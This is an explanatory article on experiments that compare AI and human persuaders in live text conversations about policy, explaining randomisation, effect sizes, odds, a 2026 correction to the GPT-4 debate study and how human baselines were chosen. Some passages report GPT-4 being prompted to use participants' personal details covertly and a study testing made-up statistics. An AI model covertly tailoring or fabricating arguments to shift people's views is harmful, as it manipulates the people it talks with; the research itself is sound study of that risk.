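# Experiments that compare AI and human persuaders in live conversations about policy

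## What do these experiments measure?

These randomised experiments measure how far a person's opinion on a political issue moves when a persuader tries to change their mind in a live text conversation, and whether it moves further with an AI persuader than with a human one. The AI is a large language model, a program that generates text in reply to text, of the kind behind ChatGPT. The persuadee is the person whose opinion the researchers track, and the stance is the position the persuader argues for, such as "the UK should raise the state pension age".

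Most of the evidence comes from two papers. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 US participants debated either one another or OpenAI's GPT-4. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with human persuaders in four UK studies. The humans ranged from ordinary online study participants to champion debaters and professional canvassers. Text is a realistic medium for political persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues note that political campaigns now send billions of text messages each election cycle, and some platforms let volunteers hold two-way conversations with voters.

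### The basic experiment

In the UK trials on policy opinions, a persuadee first read a stance and rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100. Software then assigned them a partner at random. The two exchanged typed messages for two to ten turns, each consisting of a message from the persuadee and the persuader's reply. The median conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes. After the conversation, the persuadee rated the same stance again. Nobody told persuadees whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

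Randomly assigning partners lets researchers make causal claims. If persuadees picked their own partners, those who chose the AI might be younger, more curious or less sure of their views, and those traits could explain any difference in how far their opinions moved. Random assignment spreads such traits evenly across the groups, apart from chance differences that shrink as the groups grow. A difference in final opinion too large to be due to chance must then come from the partner.

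That inference covers only what was assigned at random. In the study reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, published in August 2026, about 1,500 UK participants went through the same sequence of rating, chatting and rating again, but every partner was a chatbot. The study varied disclosure, such as a statement of the chatbot's persuasive intent, so its results concern disclosure and don't compare chatbots with humans. The groups may also no longer be alike if persuadees with one kind of partner quit more often before the second rating, a problem researchers call attrition.

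Opinions can also drift without persuasion. A person who rates the same statement twice may have thought about it in between, or may place the slider a little differently. Researchers can measure that drift with a control group, whose members go through the same steps but encounter no argument for the stance. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) tested written messages and gave its control group a neutral text on an irrelevant topic, such as the history of skiing. Hackenburg and colleagues used an active control, in which persuadees chatted with an AI about a neutral, non-political subject, so that every group spent time typing to a partner. Salvi and colleagues had no such group and used debates between two humans as their baseline. Their design can show whether GPT-4 moved people further than humans did, but not how far either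 moved people compared with no persuasion.

Both teams preregistered their trials, which means they filed a dated plan of the design and main analysis before collecting data. This matters because researchers can analyse one experiment in many defensible ways, and someone who tries them all will often find one with a striking result. Researchers can still change a preregistered plan, but readers can see the changes. Salvi and colleagues planned nine experimental conditions, plus a possible extra one on some topics, in which human debaters would see personal details about their opponents. They then ran the extra condition on every topic, for a total of twelve conditions, and published the originally planned analysis alongside the new one. Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered all four of their studies but not the follow-up survey they ran in September 2026, though they analysed it with the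 models they had already registered.

### From ratings to a persuasive effect

Take an invented trial with three groups, each of which starts with an average agreement of 50.

| Group | Average before | Average after | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 50 | 51 | (reference) |
| Human partner | 50 | 58 | 58 − 51 = 7 pp |
| AI partner | 50 | 64 | 64 − 51 = 13 pp |

The persuasive effect is the average agreement after a persuasive conversation minus the average agreement in the control group. Agreement in the control group rose by one point without anyone arguing for the stance, so the effect excludes that rise. Humans moved opinion by 7 percentage points (pp) and the AI by 13. The AI's effect was 6 pp larger, which is also the difference between the two averages after conversation (64 − 58), because the control group's average cancels out. Since 13 is about 86% more than 7,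 the same gap could be reported as "86% more", which sounds much bigger than "6 pp more".

A percentage point (pp) here is one point on the 0–100 agreement scale, so an effect of 13 pp does not mean that 13% of people switched sides. Suppose everyone in the AI group rose by 14 points and the control group rose by one, which gives an effect of 13 pp. If half of the AI group began at 20 and half at 80, they end at 34 and 94. The average rises from 50 to 64, as in the table, but no opponent becomes a supporter. If half began at 40 and half at 60, they end at 54 and 74. The average rises by the same amount, but every opponent crosses the midpoint, so 50% of the group switches sides.

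The number of people who switch sides has to be counted separately from the average effect. Hackenburg and colleagues found that, among people who initially opposed the stance, 48% of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked with a human, depending on the type of persuader. The AI's average effect in the same studies was about 14 percentage points. Salvi and colleagues used a scale of 1 to 5 and reported their main results as odds, so their figures can't be converted directly into either the share of people who switched sides or an average effect in percentage points.

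Groups never start with exactly the same ratings, so researchers adjust for where people began. Hackenburg and colleagues fitted a regression, a statistical model that predicts each final rating from the starting rating, the issue, the number of conversations the persuadee had already held and the group. The persuasive effect is the expected difference in final rating between two people who began at the same rating on the same issue but had different partners. The model also has a term for each persuader, because one debater's conversations are likely to resemble each other. In the first study, 56 elite debaters held 1,030 conversations, and treating these as independent could make the result look more precise than it is.

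Any such estimate comes from a limited number of people, and a second run of the same experiment would give a somewhat different figure. A 95% confidence interval expresses that uncertainty. It is a range calculated by a method that, over many repetitions of the experiment, would capture the true value about 95 times in 100. For a simple comparison of two groups with *n* people each, whose ratings have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of *s*, the interval is roughly:

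difference ± 1.96 × *s* × √(2/*n*)

In the invented trial, the gap between AI and human persuaders is 6 percentage points. If the standard deviation is 20 points, the 95% confidence interval with 1,000 people per group runs from about 4.2 to 7.8 points, which is hard to reconcile with a true gap of zero. With 50 people per group, the interval runs from about −1.8 to 13.8 points, so a 6-point gap could easily be due to chance.

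Two things may still differ when the interval for the difference between them includes zero. In one of the experiments by Bai and colleagues, an AI-written message raised support for a public smoking ban by 3.6 points more than the neutral text did (interval 1.9 to 5.3). The difference between AI-written messages and messages written by laypeople was 0.3 points (interval −1.6 to 2.1). The AI messages clearly worked, and they may have been slightly better or slightly worse than the human ones, but a difference of five points in either direction is very unlikely.

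### Three things called persuasiveness

These experiments measure how much a conversation changes a participant's opinion. Other research uses "persuasion" for different measurements, and a high score on one measure does not necessarily mean a high score on the others.

Several AI studies measure persuasiveness the way competitive debating does, by whether a judge declares the speaker the winner, but they use another AI as the judge. The system in *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (2025) won 85% of 20 simulated debates against human-written cases. An AI judge picked the winners from transcripts, without any input from voters. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own* (2025) also defines persuasiveness as a win rate, or how often a judge picks a debater's answer. A rate of 0.5 means that two debaters are equally good.

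A live audience can come closer to measuring opinion. When IBM's Project Debater, an early AI debating system, met the champion debater Harish Natarajan in February 2019, the audience voted on the motion before and after the debate, and the side that gained more votes would win. Slonim, Bilu and colleagues (2021) point out the weakness of this method in *An autonomous debating system*. Before the debate, 79% of the audience already favoured the motion, which was to subsidise preschool, and 13% opposed it, so Project Debater, arguing in favour, could win over at most 21% of the room, while Natarajan could win over 87%. The voters were also onlookers, who could not raise their own doubts with either speaker.

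Researchers can also measure persuasiveness by asking readers to rate how convincing a message is. Such ratings are easy to collect, but researchers disagree about how well they stand in for real changes of opinion. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, an experiment on political advertising that itself relied on ratings, sets out both sides. Some studies find that people who rate a message as more persuasive also change their minds more. Critics reply that this correlation among readers doesn't necessarily show which of two messages works better. For example, advert A might get an average rating of 70 and shift opinion by 3 points, while advert B gets 60 and shifts it by 5. Within each advert's audience, the people who rate it highest may still be the ones who change their minds most, even though the average ratings favour the less effective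 advert. In support of ratings, the same paper cites a randomised study in which vaping-prevention adverts that people found more persuasive led to lower susceptibility to vaping much later.

Political experience doesn't seem to remove the need to measure changes in opinion directly. In a study described in Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), people who work for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy groups were no better than members of the public at predicting the effects of 172 campaign messages on 21 issues.

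### Why conversation needs its own experiments

In a live conversation, the persuadee can object, ask for evidence or change the subject, and the persuader can respond to that person's objections, so no two persuadees receive the same treatment. Because there is no fixed text to assign, researchers randomly assign each persuadee an AI or human partner and average over the resulting conversations.

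Results from written messages may not carry over to live conversations. Bai and colleagues found AI-written and lay-written messages about equally effective, but their experiments, run in late 2022, used models that are now several generations old and didn't let participants reply. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, compared the two formats directly, using the same models. A conversation with GPT-4o moved UK adults 2.9 pp (41%) further than a 200-word message written by the same model. For GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.6 pp (52%). Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that AI messages built around interaction were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one on controversial US issues. Interaction may still have produced a gain too small for their studies to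 detect, and the direct comparison is the better guide to live chats. Even so, the advantage of conversation seems to depend on how researchers set it up.

The choice of human opponent matters as much as the choice of format. Showing that an AI moves opinion further than unmotivated strangers do doesn't show that it would beat skilled advocates, who may know the issue, have practised and have a financial stake in the outcome. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that human baselines need to be more rigorous and transparent for comparisons between AI models and people to mean much. Salvi and colleagues recruited their human debaters from an online pool of paid study participants and suggested that later work include experts from competitive debating, political campaigns or public communication. Across the three UK studies of policy opinions, the AI's lead was 8.2 pp over online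 participants hired without regard to skill and 4.6 pp over elite debaters.

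## What happened when GPT-4 debated ordinary people?

In the trial by Salvi and colleagues, when GPT-4 had a few personal details about the person it was debating, it moved opinions further than human opponents did. Without those details, its lead over humans was small enough to be due to chance. The team collected its data between December 2023 and April 2024 using a June 2023 version of GPT-4, so the results describe an early model.

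Each human participant debated an opponent and both tried to persuade each other, whereas in the UK trials only the persuader had a stance to defend. The researchers measured how far each participant moved towards the opponent's side.

### How a debate ran

The team recruited participants through the paid-study website Prolific and let each person debate only once. Participants first filled in a survey about their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Every five minutes, software randomly assigned everyone who had finished the survey to a condition and matched them with an opponent. It then drew a question, such as "Should students have to wear school uniforms?", and randomly told one party to argue in favour and the other against.

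| Stage | Time | What participants did |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | 1 minute | Rated their agreement from 1 to 5, before learning which side they would argue |
| Opening | 4 minutes | Set out their main arguments |
| Rebuttal | 3 minutes | Responded to the opponent's opening |
| Conclusion | 3 minutes | Answered the rebuttal or restated their case |

Afterwards, participants rated their agreement again and guessed whether their opponent was a human or an AI. The researchers then told them the answer.

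The trial has a "2 × 2 × 3" design because the researchers varied three things:

- whether the opponent was a human or GPT-4
- whether or not the opponent received the participant's survey answers
- whether the question came from a set on which people held weak, medium or strong opinions.

These combine into 12 conditions with 50 debates each, or 600 debates in total. Half were between two humans, which took 600 people, and half were between a human and GPT-4, which took 300, so the trial needed 900 people.

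*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), an earlier working paper on the first 820 participants, includes the exact instructions to GPT-4. When GPT-4 had the survey answers, its instructions were to "astutely use this information" to persuade its opponent, without ever mentioning it. The prompt marked political orientation as "important!". Human opponents who received the same answers had no extra time to read them or work out how to use them.

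Human debaters who pasted in arguments from ChatGPT would have spoiled the comparison, so the researchers warned participants that they would exclude anyone who used AI tools. They read every debate and replaced 20 that showed signs of AI use or plagiarism, along with another 13 that had empty, nonsensical or incomplete answers.

The 30 questions came from a pool of 60 that US residents had rated. The researchers dropped the ten questions with the most one-sided answers and the 20 that seemed hardest to debate. They sorted the rest into three sets of ten by opinion strength, which is the average distance of the ratings from 3, the neutral score. If everyone answers 3, the strength is 0, and if half answer 1 and half answer 5, it is 2.

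These labels don't match everyday ideas of a heated issue. In the working paper's list, the low-strength questions include abortion and the death penalty, while the high-strength ones include school uniforms. Only 20 people rated each question, so some questions may be in their group by chance.

### From ratings to odds

A participant who argued PRO moves towards the opponent when their agreement with the proposition falls. A participant who argued CON does so when it rises. To put everyone on one scale, Salvi and colleagues flipped the ratings of the PRO side. If *A* is the rating from 1 to 5, then:

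- score = 6 − *A* for a participant who argued PRO
- score = *A* for a participant who argued CON

Suppose someone argues for school uniforms and their agreement falls from 4 to 3. Their flipped score rises from 2 to 3, a move of one step towards the opponent. Flipping is valid only if the scale is symmetrical around 3, so that rating a proposition 4 is the same as rating its opposite 2.

The simplest analysis would compare average scores. That treats every step on the scale as equally large, and people may not use the scale that way. The step from "strongly disagree" to the next answer could reflect a bigger change of mind than the step from there to neutral. The researchers therefore chose a model that uses only the order of the answers, called a partial proportional odds model. For each cut-off *a* from 1 to 4, it estimates the odds that a person's final score is above *a*. Odds are the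 probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 30% chance corresponds to odds of 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. The model has the form:

log [P(final score ≤ *a*) / P(final score > *a*)] = β<sub>*a*</sub> + β<sub>*Aa*</sub> × starting score − β<sub>*T*</sub> × condition

The first term is a baseline for each cut-off, the second adjusts for the person's starting opinion, and β<sub>*T*</sub> is the effect of the type of opponent. The model is "partial" because the influence of the starting opinion can differ between cut-offs, while the effect of the opponent must be the same at all of them. A positive β<sub>*T*</sub> means higher odds of ending closer to the opponent's side. Raising *e* to the power β<sub>*T*</sub> gives the factor that multiplies the odds. For GPT-4 with personal details, the factor was 1.812, which the paper reports as an 81.2% increase.

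If 30% of people who debate a human end up above some cut-off, an 81.2% increase in odds would raise that share to about 44%, because the odds would go from 0.43 to 0.78 (0.43 × 1.812). The increase doesn't mean that 81.2% more people changed their minds.

The paper's other headline number, 64.4%, is a conversion of the same result:

1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 1.812 / 2.812 = 0.644

Suppose we pair people at random, one from each group in the example. In about 31% of pairs, only the person who debated GPT-4 is above the cut-off, and in about 17%, only the person who debated a human is. The remaining pairs, just over half, are ties, where both people or neither are above it. Leaving out ties, the person who debated GPT-4 is ahead in 64.4% of pairs, and that figure is the same whatever percentage the example starts from.

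The conversion from odds to 64.4% is exact for a single cut-off on the five-answer scale. Across all five answers the share is slightly lower, and on an infinitely fine scale the same odds would give about 60%. The 64.4% also does not measure how often GPT-4 beat human debaters, because no participant debated both kinds of opponent on the same question.

### What the trial found

The table compares each type of opponent with a human who had no personal details about the participant. The figures combine all three sets of questions.

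| Opponent | People measured | Change in odds of ending closer to the opponent's side | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, no details | 300 | (reference) | |
| GPT-4 with details | 150 | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4, no details | 150 | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with details | 150 | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

In human debates where one person had details about the other, the analysis counts only the person those details described, so the numbers add up to 750 rather than 900. GPT-4 with details is the only condition whose interval excludes zero. GPT-4 without details may have been somewhat better than humans or slightly worse. Humans did no better with the details than without them, and possibly did worse.

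The researchers also fitted an ordinary linear regression, which is easier to interpret but less suited to this kind of scale. In that analysis, people who debated GPT-4 when it had their personal details ended about a third of a step closer to their opponent on the scale than people who debated a human (0.36 points, interval 0.12 to 0.60).

Part of that gap exists because people who debated humans moved, on average, further from their opponent's position. In the working paper, Salvi and colleagues report that average scores fell by 0.22 in ordinary human debates. Average scores also fell against GPT-4 without details and against humans with details. They rose only against GPT-4 with details, by 0.14.

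The researchers think people partly persuaded themselves. Participants wrote their own opening before they saw the opponent's, and arguing for a position can make it more convincing to the person arguing. The researchers call the result a hardening of opinions, but because software assigned the sides at random, participants drifted towards the side they had to defend, which was often not the side they had started on. For example, an opponent of school uniforms who argued for them and came away a little less opposed counts as hardening. Without a control group, the trial can't show how much of GPT-4's effect came from winning people over and how much from limiting this self-persuasion.

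On the high-strength questions, the advantage of GPT-4 with details was +64.2%, with an interval from −14.7% to +216.1%. That interval includes both zero and the overall estimate of +81.2%, so the effect on these questions may have been just as large as it was overall. The data therefore don't support the conclusion in Gizmodo's *AI Can Beat You in a Debate* that the model had a harder time with entrenched positions. In the working paper, the set a question came from had little to do with how strongly participants felt about it, and their own starting ratings were a much better predictor of whether they would change their answer. People who began with a moderate opinion (2 or 4) were more likely to change it, in either direction, than people who began at neutral, while people who began at 1 or 5 were about as likely to change as those at neutral.

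The working paper also reports one statistically significant difference between demographic groups. Republicans had 60% higher odds than Democrats of ending closer to their opponent's position (interval 6% to 141%). But the analysis estimated 25 demographic differences, and about one of that many would usually look significant by chance alone.

About three in four participants who debated GPT-4 correctly identified it as an AI, while those who debated a human guessed right 52% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Participants who thought their opponent was an AI had 37.4% higher odds of moving towards its position (interval 3.0% to 83.3%). They may have found it easier to concede to a machine, or they may have found the arguments so well written that they concluded an AI had produced them. Adjusting for these beliefs only lowered the estimate for GPT-4 with details from +81.2%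 to +70.2%. However, participants formed their beliefs during the debate, so the adjustment can't fully separate the two explanations. By contrast, *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025) reports that people in another set of human–AI debates were more critical of a model's arguments when they knew that AI was involved. Telling a random half of participants who their opponent is would be a cleaner test, and Salvi and colleagues suggest it for future work.

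### The September 2026 correction

The original article concluded that GPT-4 was more persuasive with personal details than without them. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, withdrew that conclusion because of a calculation error. The regression compares every condition with a reference, normally the human opponent without details, so the researchers had to make GPT-4 without details the reference to compare the two versions of GPT-4. They originally reported a P-value of 0.04 for this comparison, but when they reran it with the correct reference, they got 0.0678, which the article now rounds to 0.07.

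A P-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two conditions were equally persuasive. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when the P-value is below 0.05, and the corrected value is just above that.

In the table above, GPT-4 multiplied the odds by 1.812 with details and by 1.219 without them. The ratio is 1.487, so the odds were 48.7% higher with details than without. The 95% interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6%. With 150 people in each group, the estimate is uncertain enough that both versions could have been equally persuasive, even though only the version with details beat humans by a significant margin.

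The trial therefore can't establish that personalisation added anything, but it doesn't rule out a benefit either, because the interval includes effects that more than double the odds. If the true effect were as large as the estimate, the researchers would have needed roughly 350 people in each GPT-4 group, instead of 150, for an 80% chance of detecting it.

The corrected article still says that GPT-4 used personal information more effectively than humans did, but the evidence for this is also borderline. With the information, the odds were 1.487 times as high for GPT-4 and 0.843 times as high for humans, a ratio of 1.76. If the groups are treated as independent, the published intervals imply a range of about 1.0 to 3.1 for this ratio. A ratio of 1 would mean that GPT-4 gained no more from the information than humans did.

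GPT-4 seemed to tailor its arguments. Salvi describes debates about a universal basic income in which the model presented the policy to Republicans as a source of growth and innovation and to Democrats as a way to reduce inequality (Dolan, 2025, *Scientists demonstrate that "AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality"*). Its writing style hardly changed when it had personal details, so the researchers suspect that any benefit came from its choice of arguments. Their trial does not show whether those choices persuaded anyone who would not have been persuaded anyway.

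Other experiments give little reason to expect a large effect from personalisation. In the *Levers* paper, which had almost 77,000 participants, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that personalisation mattered less than prompting and post-training, the further training a model receives after it has learned to predict text. Prompting raised persuasiveness by up to 27% and post-training by up to 51%. In that study's conversations, only the AI had a stance to defend.

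Debate experiments on personalisation have been small. *Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025) tested personalised arguments alongside other strategies, including made-up statistics, on 33 people, too few to compare the strategies with confidence. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) randomly assigned 266 people to read static statements, debate a standard chatbot or debate a personalised one. Participants' opinions barely changed, but the chatbots drifted towards the position of the person they were debating. Salvi and colleagues gave GPT-4 clearer instructions in their trial, with a prompt at each stage telling it to argue its assigned side or answer its opponent.

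Much of the press coverage still repeats the old interpretation. Dolan's article says that GPT-4 with personal information was "significantly more persuasive than any other opponent", which would include GPT-4 without that information. TechRadar's *Le pedí a ChatGPT que me hiciera cambiar de opinión*, the Spanish version of an article from July 2026, reports that personalised AI messages beat both human messages and non-personalised AI 64% of the time. The summary in Science Media Centre Spain's *In online debates, GPT-4 can be more persuasive than humans* (2025) credits the result to the model's ability to personalise.

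Gizmodo also misreported the 64.4% figure, writing that GPT-4 was "64.4% more persuasive" than humans. The figure is the share of comparisons, excluding ties, in which GPT-4 was more persuasive. The summary in Scimex's *Could ChatGPT be more persuasive than people?* makes the same error, though the publisher's press release directly below it has the correct description.

Strong claims about personalisation date from the working paper. EPFL's *AI's new power of persuasion*, a university news article about the first 820 participants, quotes Robert West, one of the researchers, calling the technology "Cambridge Analytica on steroids", a reference to the political consultancy that used Facebook data to target voters. The working paper already included the P-value of 0.04, so the claim that personal details made GPT-4 more persuasive had been public for more than two years when the correction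 appeared.

### How fair was the contest?

Software assigned the human persuaders' sides at random, so many defended a position they didn't hold and may have argued less convincingly. To check this, Salvi and colleagues added the human persuaders' own starting opinions to the model, and found no significant effect on how far the other person moved (P = 0.22). They also repeated the main analysis using only human persuaders who agreed with their assigned side. GPT-4 with details still came out ahead, by 122.8%, but the interval ran from 6.2% to 367.3%. This is some evidence that GPT-4 wasn't merely beating half-hearted opponents, though the sample was too small to estimate the size of its lead precisely.

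Because sides were assigned at random, some people agreed with their opponent before the debate began, which left them little room to move towards the opponent's view. This applied equally to debates with humans and with GPT-4, so it doesn't favour either. But it means the results don't measure how well either persuader wins over people who disagree.

Human opponents also had little reason to try hard. The researchers told participants to be as persuasive as possible, but paid everyone the same $3.15 for a session that typically lasted 16 minutes, whether or not they changed anyone's mind. In the UK trials, by contrast, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues offered expert persuaders cash bonuses. Participants in the GPT-4 study also had only four minutes to write an opening, which was especially short for those who had to take in their opponent's personal details at the same time. That group's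 poor result is weak evidence of what a campaign worker could do with the same information and an hour to prepare.

The prompt put GPT-4 at a disadvantage by limiting it to one or two sentences per stage and telling it not to address its opponent directly unless the opponent did so first. The humans wrote more, so GPT-4 can't have beaten them by producing more text. Its messages were harder to read and relied more on logical reasoning and facts, while the humans told more stories and appealed more to trust and to what they had in common with their opponent. The researchers didn't test whether more space or a more human style would have made GPT-4 more persuasive, but they expected that better prompts, additional training or richer personal data, such as personality traits, would.

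## Who were the human persuaders, and were they given a fair chance?

In the UK trials, AI faced four groups of human persuaders: randomly recruited laypeople, laypeople who had done well in a persuasion tournament, elite debaters and professional canvassers. The stronger groups were well paid, could win cash prizes and had some time to prepare, so they probably didn't lose for lack of effort. But they had much less chance to learn which of their arguments worked. The debaters and canvassers were also experts in tasks that only partly resemble a typed conversation with a stranger.

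Earlier comparisons mostly used human persuaders who had signed up online. Hackenburg and Ibrahim point out that in previous research on political messages, non-experts on crowd-sourcing platforms wrote the human messages, which can be of poor quality. The UK trials were meant to provide stronger competition. *Can AI Out-Argue a World Champion?* (Hackenburg, 2026), the abstract of a talk in Cambridge three months before the paper came out, describes them as a series of contests against increasingly elite persuaders.

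### Four kinds of persuader

The 132 random laypeople were a UK-representative sample from Prolific, which Salvi and colleagues also used. They held 1,108 conversations, about eight each, without any practice or advance notice. Their results show how well an ordinary adult argues for an assigned stance. The researchers matched their pay to that in an earlier comparison of AI with crowd workers, so that readers could compare the results.

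An average can hide a few very good persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues wanted to know whether some people are consistently more persuasive than their peers, just as superforecasters are consistently better at predicting events. Before Study 1, they ran a preregistered, three-week elimination tournament in which 1,154 entrants from Prolific held 9,475 conversations with a separate pool of 2,634 persuadees. After each of the four rounds, the entrants with the highest estimated persuasive ability advanced. The researchers invited roughly the top tenth, or about 115 people, to Study 1. Of these, 87 took part, so some probably declined or dropped out. The 87 represent the upper end of persuasive ability among laypeople.

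The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international debating competition. Four were world champions, 11 were continental champions, and the group had competed for an average of 8.9 years. Including them tested how persuasive trained argument is. Previous research had found that argumentative conversations packed with facts are especially good at shifting policy opinions, and competitive debaters train to produce that kind of argument quickly.

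To test persuaders with on-the-job experience, the researchers recruited professional canvassers from the fundraising firm AppcoUK. Nineteen took part in Study 3, which used the same policy issues as the earlier studies, and 18 in Study 4, which measured donations to charity. The Study 3 group had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The researchers chose Save the Children as the charity for Study 4 to suit the canvassers. AppcoUK's team had raised £824,297 for it from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023, or about £36.50 per donor.

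Studies 3 and 4, the two with canvassers, used nearly the same people. Hackenburg and colleagues count 295 human persuaders across all four studies. Subtracting the 275 laypeople and debaters leaves 20 canvassers, so 17 of them must have taken part in both studies. Study 4 therefore mostly retested the same professionals, who had already held about 50 typed conversations each in Study 3.

### Pay, prizes and preparation

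The table shows what each group received. The coached debaters are the 43 of the original 56 who came back for Study 2 after training against the AI that had beaten them. Their notice and preparation are totals across both studies.

| Group | Hourly pay | Prizes | Average bonus per conversation | Notice | Paid preparation | Live practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | £12 | £10 for the top 10% | none | none | none | none |
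| Selected laypeople | £24 | £1,000 to £250 for the top four | about £8 | 4 days | none | 3 hours (13 conversations) |
| Elite debaters | £30 | £1,000 to £250 for the top four | about £8.50 | 21 days | about 8 hours | 1.5 hours (about 5 conversations) |
| Coached elite debaters | £30 | £1,000 to £250 for the top four | about £10 | about 6 weeks | about 16 hours | 7 hours (about 25 conversations) |
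| Professional canvassers | £140 | £1,000 to £250 for the top four | none | 7 days | none | none |

"Notice" is the time between the briefing and the first session, when persuaders could also prepare unpaid. Persuaders reported their own hours of paid preparation. Live practice was with real persuadees, in the same format as the main task. For selected laypeople it was the tournament itself, and for coached debaters it includes their Study 1 conversations and about five conversations with the AI.

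Selected laypeople and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, which depended on how they compared with the AI:

bonus = £15 × (persuader's effect ÷ AI's effect)

A debater would get a bonus of £7.50 per conversation for moving people half as far as the AI did, and £15 for matching it. Debaters averaged about £8.50 per conversation, or about £159 each, on top of their hourly pay and roughly £240 for preparation. Matching the AI would have earned a debater about £6.50 more per conversation, or around £120 more over an average of 18 conversations.

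This bonus probably motivated the typical persuader more than the prizes did. Each group competed for its own four prizes of £1,000, £750, £500 and £250. A mid-ranked debater among 56 had little chance of winning one, but still earned more for every extra point of opinion change. Canvassers had no such bonus, but only 19 of them competed, so each had a much better chance of a prize. Their hourly rate was also more than four times the debaters'.

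Laypeople selected through a tournament moved opinion 2.5 percentage points further than random laypeople, but they also earned twice as much per hour, competed for bigger prizes and had practised. Their talent may therefore explain only part of the difference. Because pay, advance notice and practice varied along with skill, the trials can't show how much each contributed.

### What a noisy tournament selects

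A tournament selects people with high scores, and a high score reflects luck as well as skill. Of two equally skilled entrants, one may score higher because they happened to meet persuadees who were ready to change their minds. The top finishers tend to have had both skill and luck, but only the skill carries over when they start again with new persuadees. Their results then fall back towards the average, which statisticians call regression to the mean.

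The size of the fall depends on how noisy the scores are. If ability and luck both follow a bell curve, the best guess of an entrant's true ability is:

expected ability = average + *r* × (score − average)

*r* = *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²/*n*)

Here *s* is the standard deviation of true ability across entrants, *e* is the standard deviation of one persuader's results from conversation to conversation, and *n* is the number of conversations each persuader holds. The factor *r* lies between 0 and 1 and gets closer to 1 as *n* grows, because good and bad luck average out.

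Entrants averaged about eight conversations each. Suppose true ability has a standard deviation of 3 points and the noise in a single conversation has a standard deviation of 20. These figures are invented, but a persuadee's opinion can easily move by 20 points for reasons that have little to do with the persuader. Then *r* = 9 / (9 + 400/8), or about 0.15, and the best guess is that an entrant who scored 13 points above average is only about 2 points better than average.

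Running several rounds helps because people who advance add conversations to their record. The selected laypeople had each held about 13 conversations by the end, which raises *r* in the example to about 0.23. The top tenth by score would then be about 2.5 points better than the average entrant, while the tenth who are actually most persuasive would be about 5 points better.

The noise in the tournament undermines the description of Study 1's selected laypeople as the best tenth of ordinary people. The 87 probably include a good number who got through on luck, and some of the best persuaders among the 1,154 probably went out in an early round. Study 1 therefore probably understates how well the true top tenth would do against AI. The noise did not inflate the selected group's own result, because the researchers measured it in new conversations after the tournament had ended.

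In the example, the understatement is too small to erase AI's lead over selected laypeople. Replacing the selected group with the true top tenth would add nearly 3 percentage points, and AI led by 5.6 points. A wider spread of ability wouldn't close that gap, because it would also make the tournament better at picking out the best people. With the same amount of luck and 13 conversations each, the true top tenth is never more than about 3 points ahead of the selected group under the formula.

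Hackenburg and colleagues applied the same reasoning when they estimated each persuader's effect. Their model pulls every estimate towards the average for that person's group, so a lucky run doesn't look like exceptional talent. But this also makes an exceptional persuader with only a dozen conversations look more ordinary than they are. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis without the adjustment, and found fewer people who seemed to beat the AI than chance alone would have produced.

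### What helped the humans and what held them back

The debaters chose the issues by deliberating and then voting for the policy stances they expected to argue most persuasively. Every other group had to argue the same stances. The ten stances include returning museum objects such as the Parthenon Marbles, keeping the monarchy and legalising physician-assisted suicide. The wording of each stance includes a drawback of the policy, such as more people in demanding jobs having to work into their late 60s if the state pension age rises.

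Choosing the issues gave the debaters an advantage over laypeople and canvassers, who argued issues that other people had picked for their own purposes. It's less clear that it helped against AI. Choosing issues helps only people who can predict where they will do well, and the Yale study found that political professionals were no better than the public at predicting which messages would work. An issue that is easy for a debater to argue may be just as easy for a language model, and AI did better on all ten.

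The persuaders had eight hours to prepare for ten issues. That is much longer than the four minutes participants in the GPT-4 trial had to write an opening, but it is still less than an hour per issue. An hour is enough to learn the main arguments and some figures, but a specialist who works on pensions or immigration every day would know far more. None of the groups consisted of such specialists.

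The lack of feedback was a more serious handicap, since cash bonuses give people a reason to improve without showing them how. In Study 1, persuaders didn't find out how far they had moved anyone, even in the practice conversations. The selected laypeople learned that they had got through a round, but not which of their tactics had worked. Someone who tries a personal story in one conversation and a list of statistics in the next can't tell from the chat alone which worked better, since a persuadee may be polite without changing their mind.

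In the three studies of policy opinions, by contrast, the researchers instructed the AI to rely on providing information, the strategy that earlier experiments had found most effective at changing attitudes. When the debaters were coached for Study 2, they saw how the researchers had prompted the AI, along with their own transcripts and a record of how far each conversation had shifted the persuadee. This made the second contest fairer than the first. Their improvement was small enough to be due to chance, so the lack of feedback in Study 1 probably did them little harm, although two four-hour sessions are a short time to change habits built up over nine years.

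Competitive debaters developed those habits for a different task, because they normally argue to win over judges. In *This House Debates AI* (2026), for example, a language model competed against human experts in Oxford-style debates. Five independent raters picked the winner of each debate and scored the speakers on 11 qualities, including clarity, confidence and originality. A debater can win this way without changing the mind of their opponent, who is there to disagree. In the UK trials, success depended only on changing the mind of the person the persuader was talking to.

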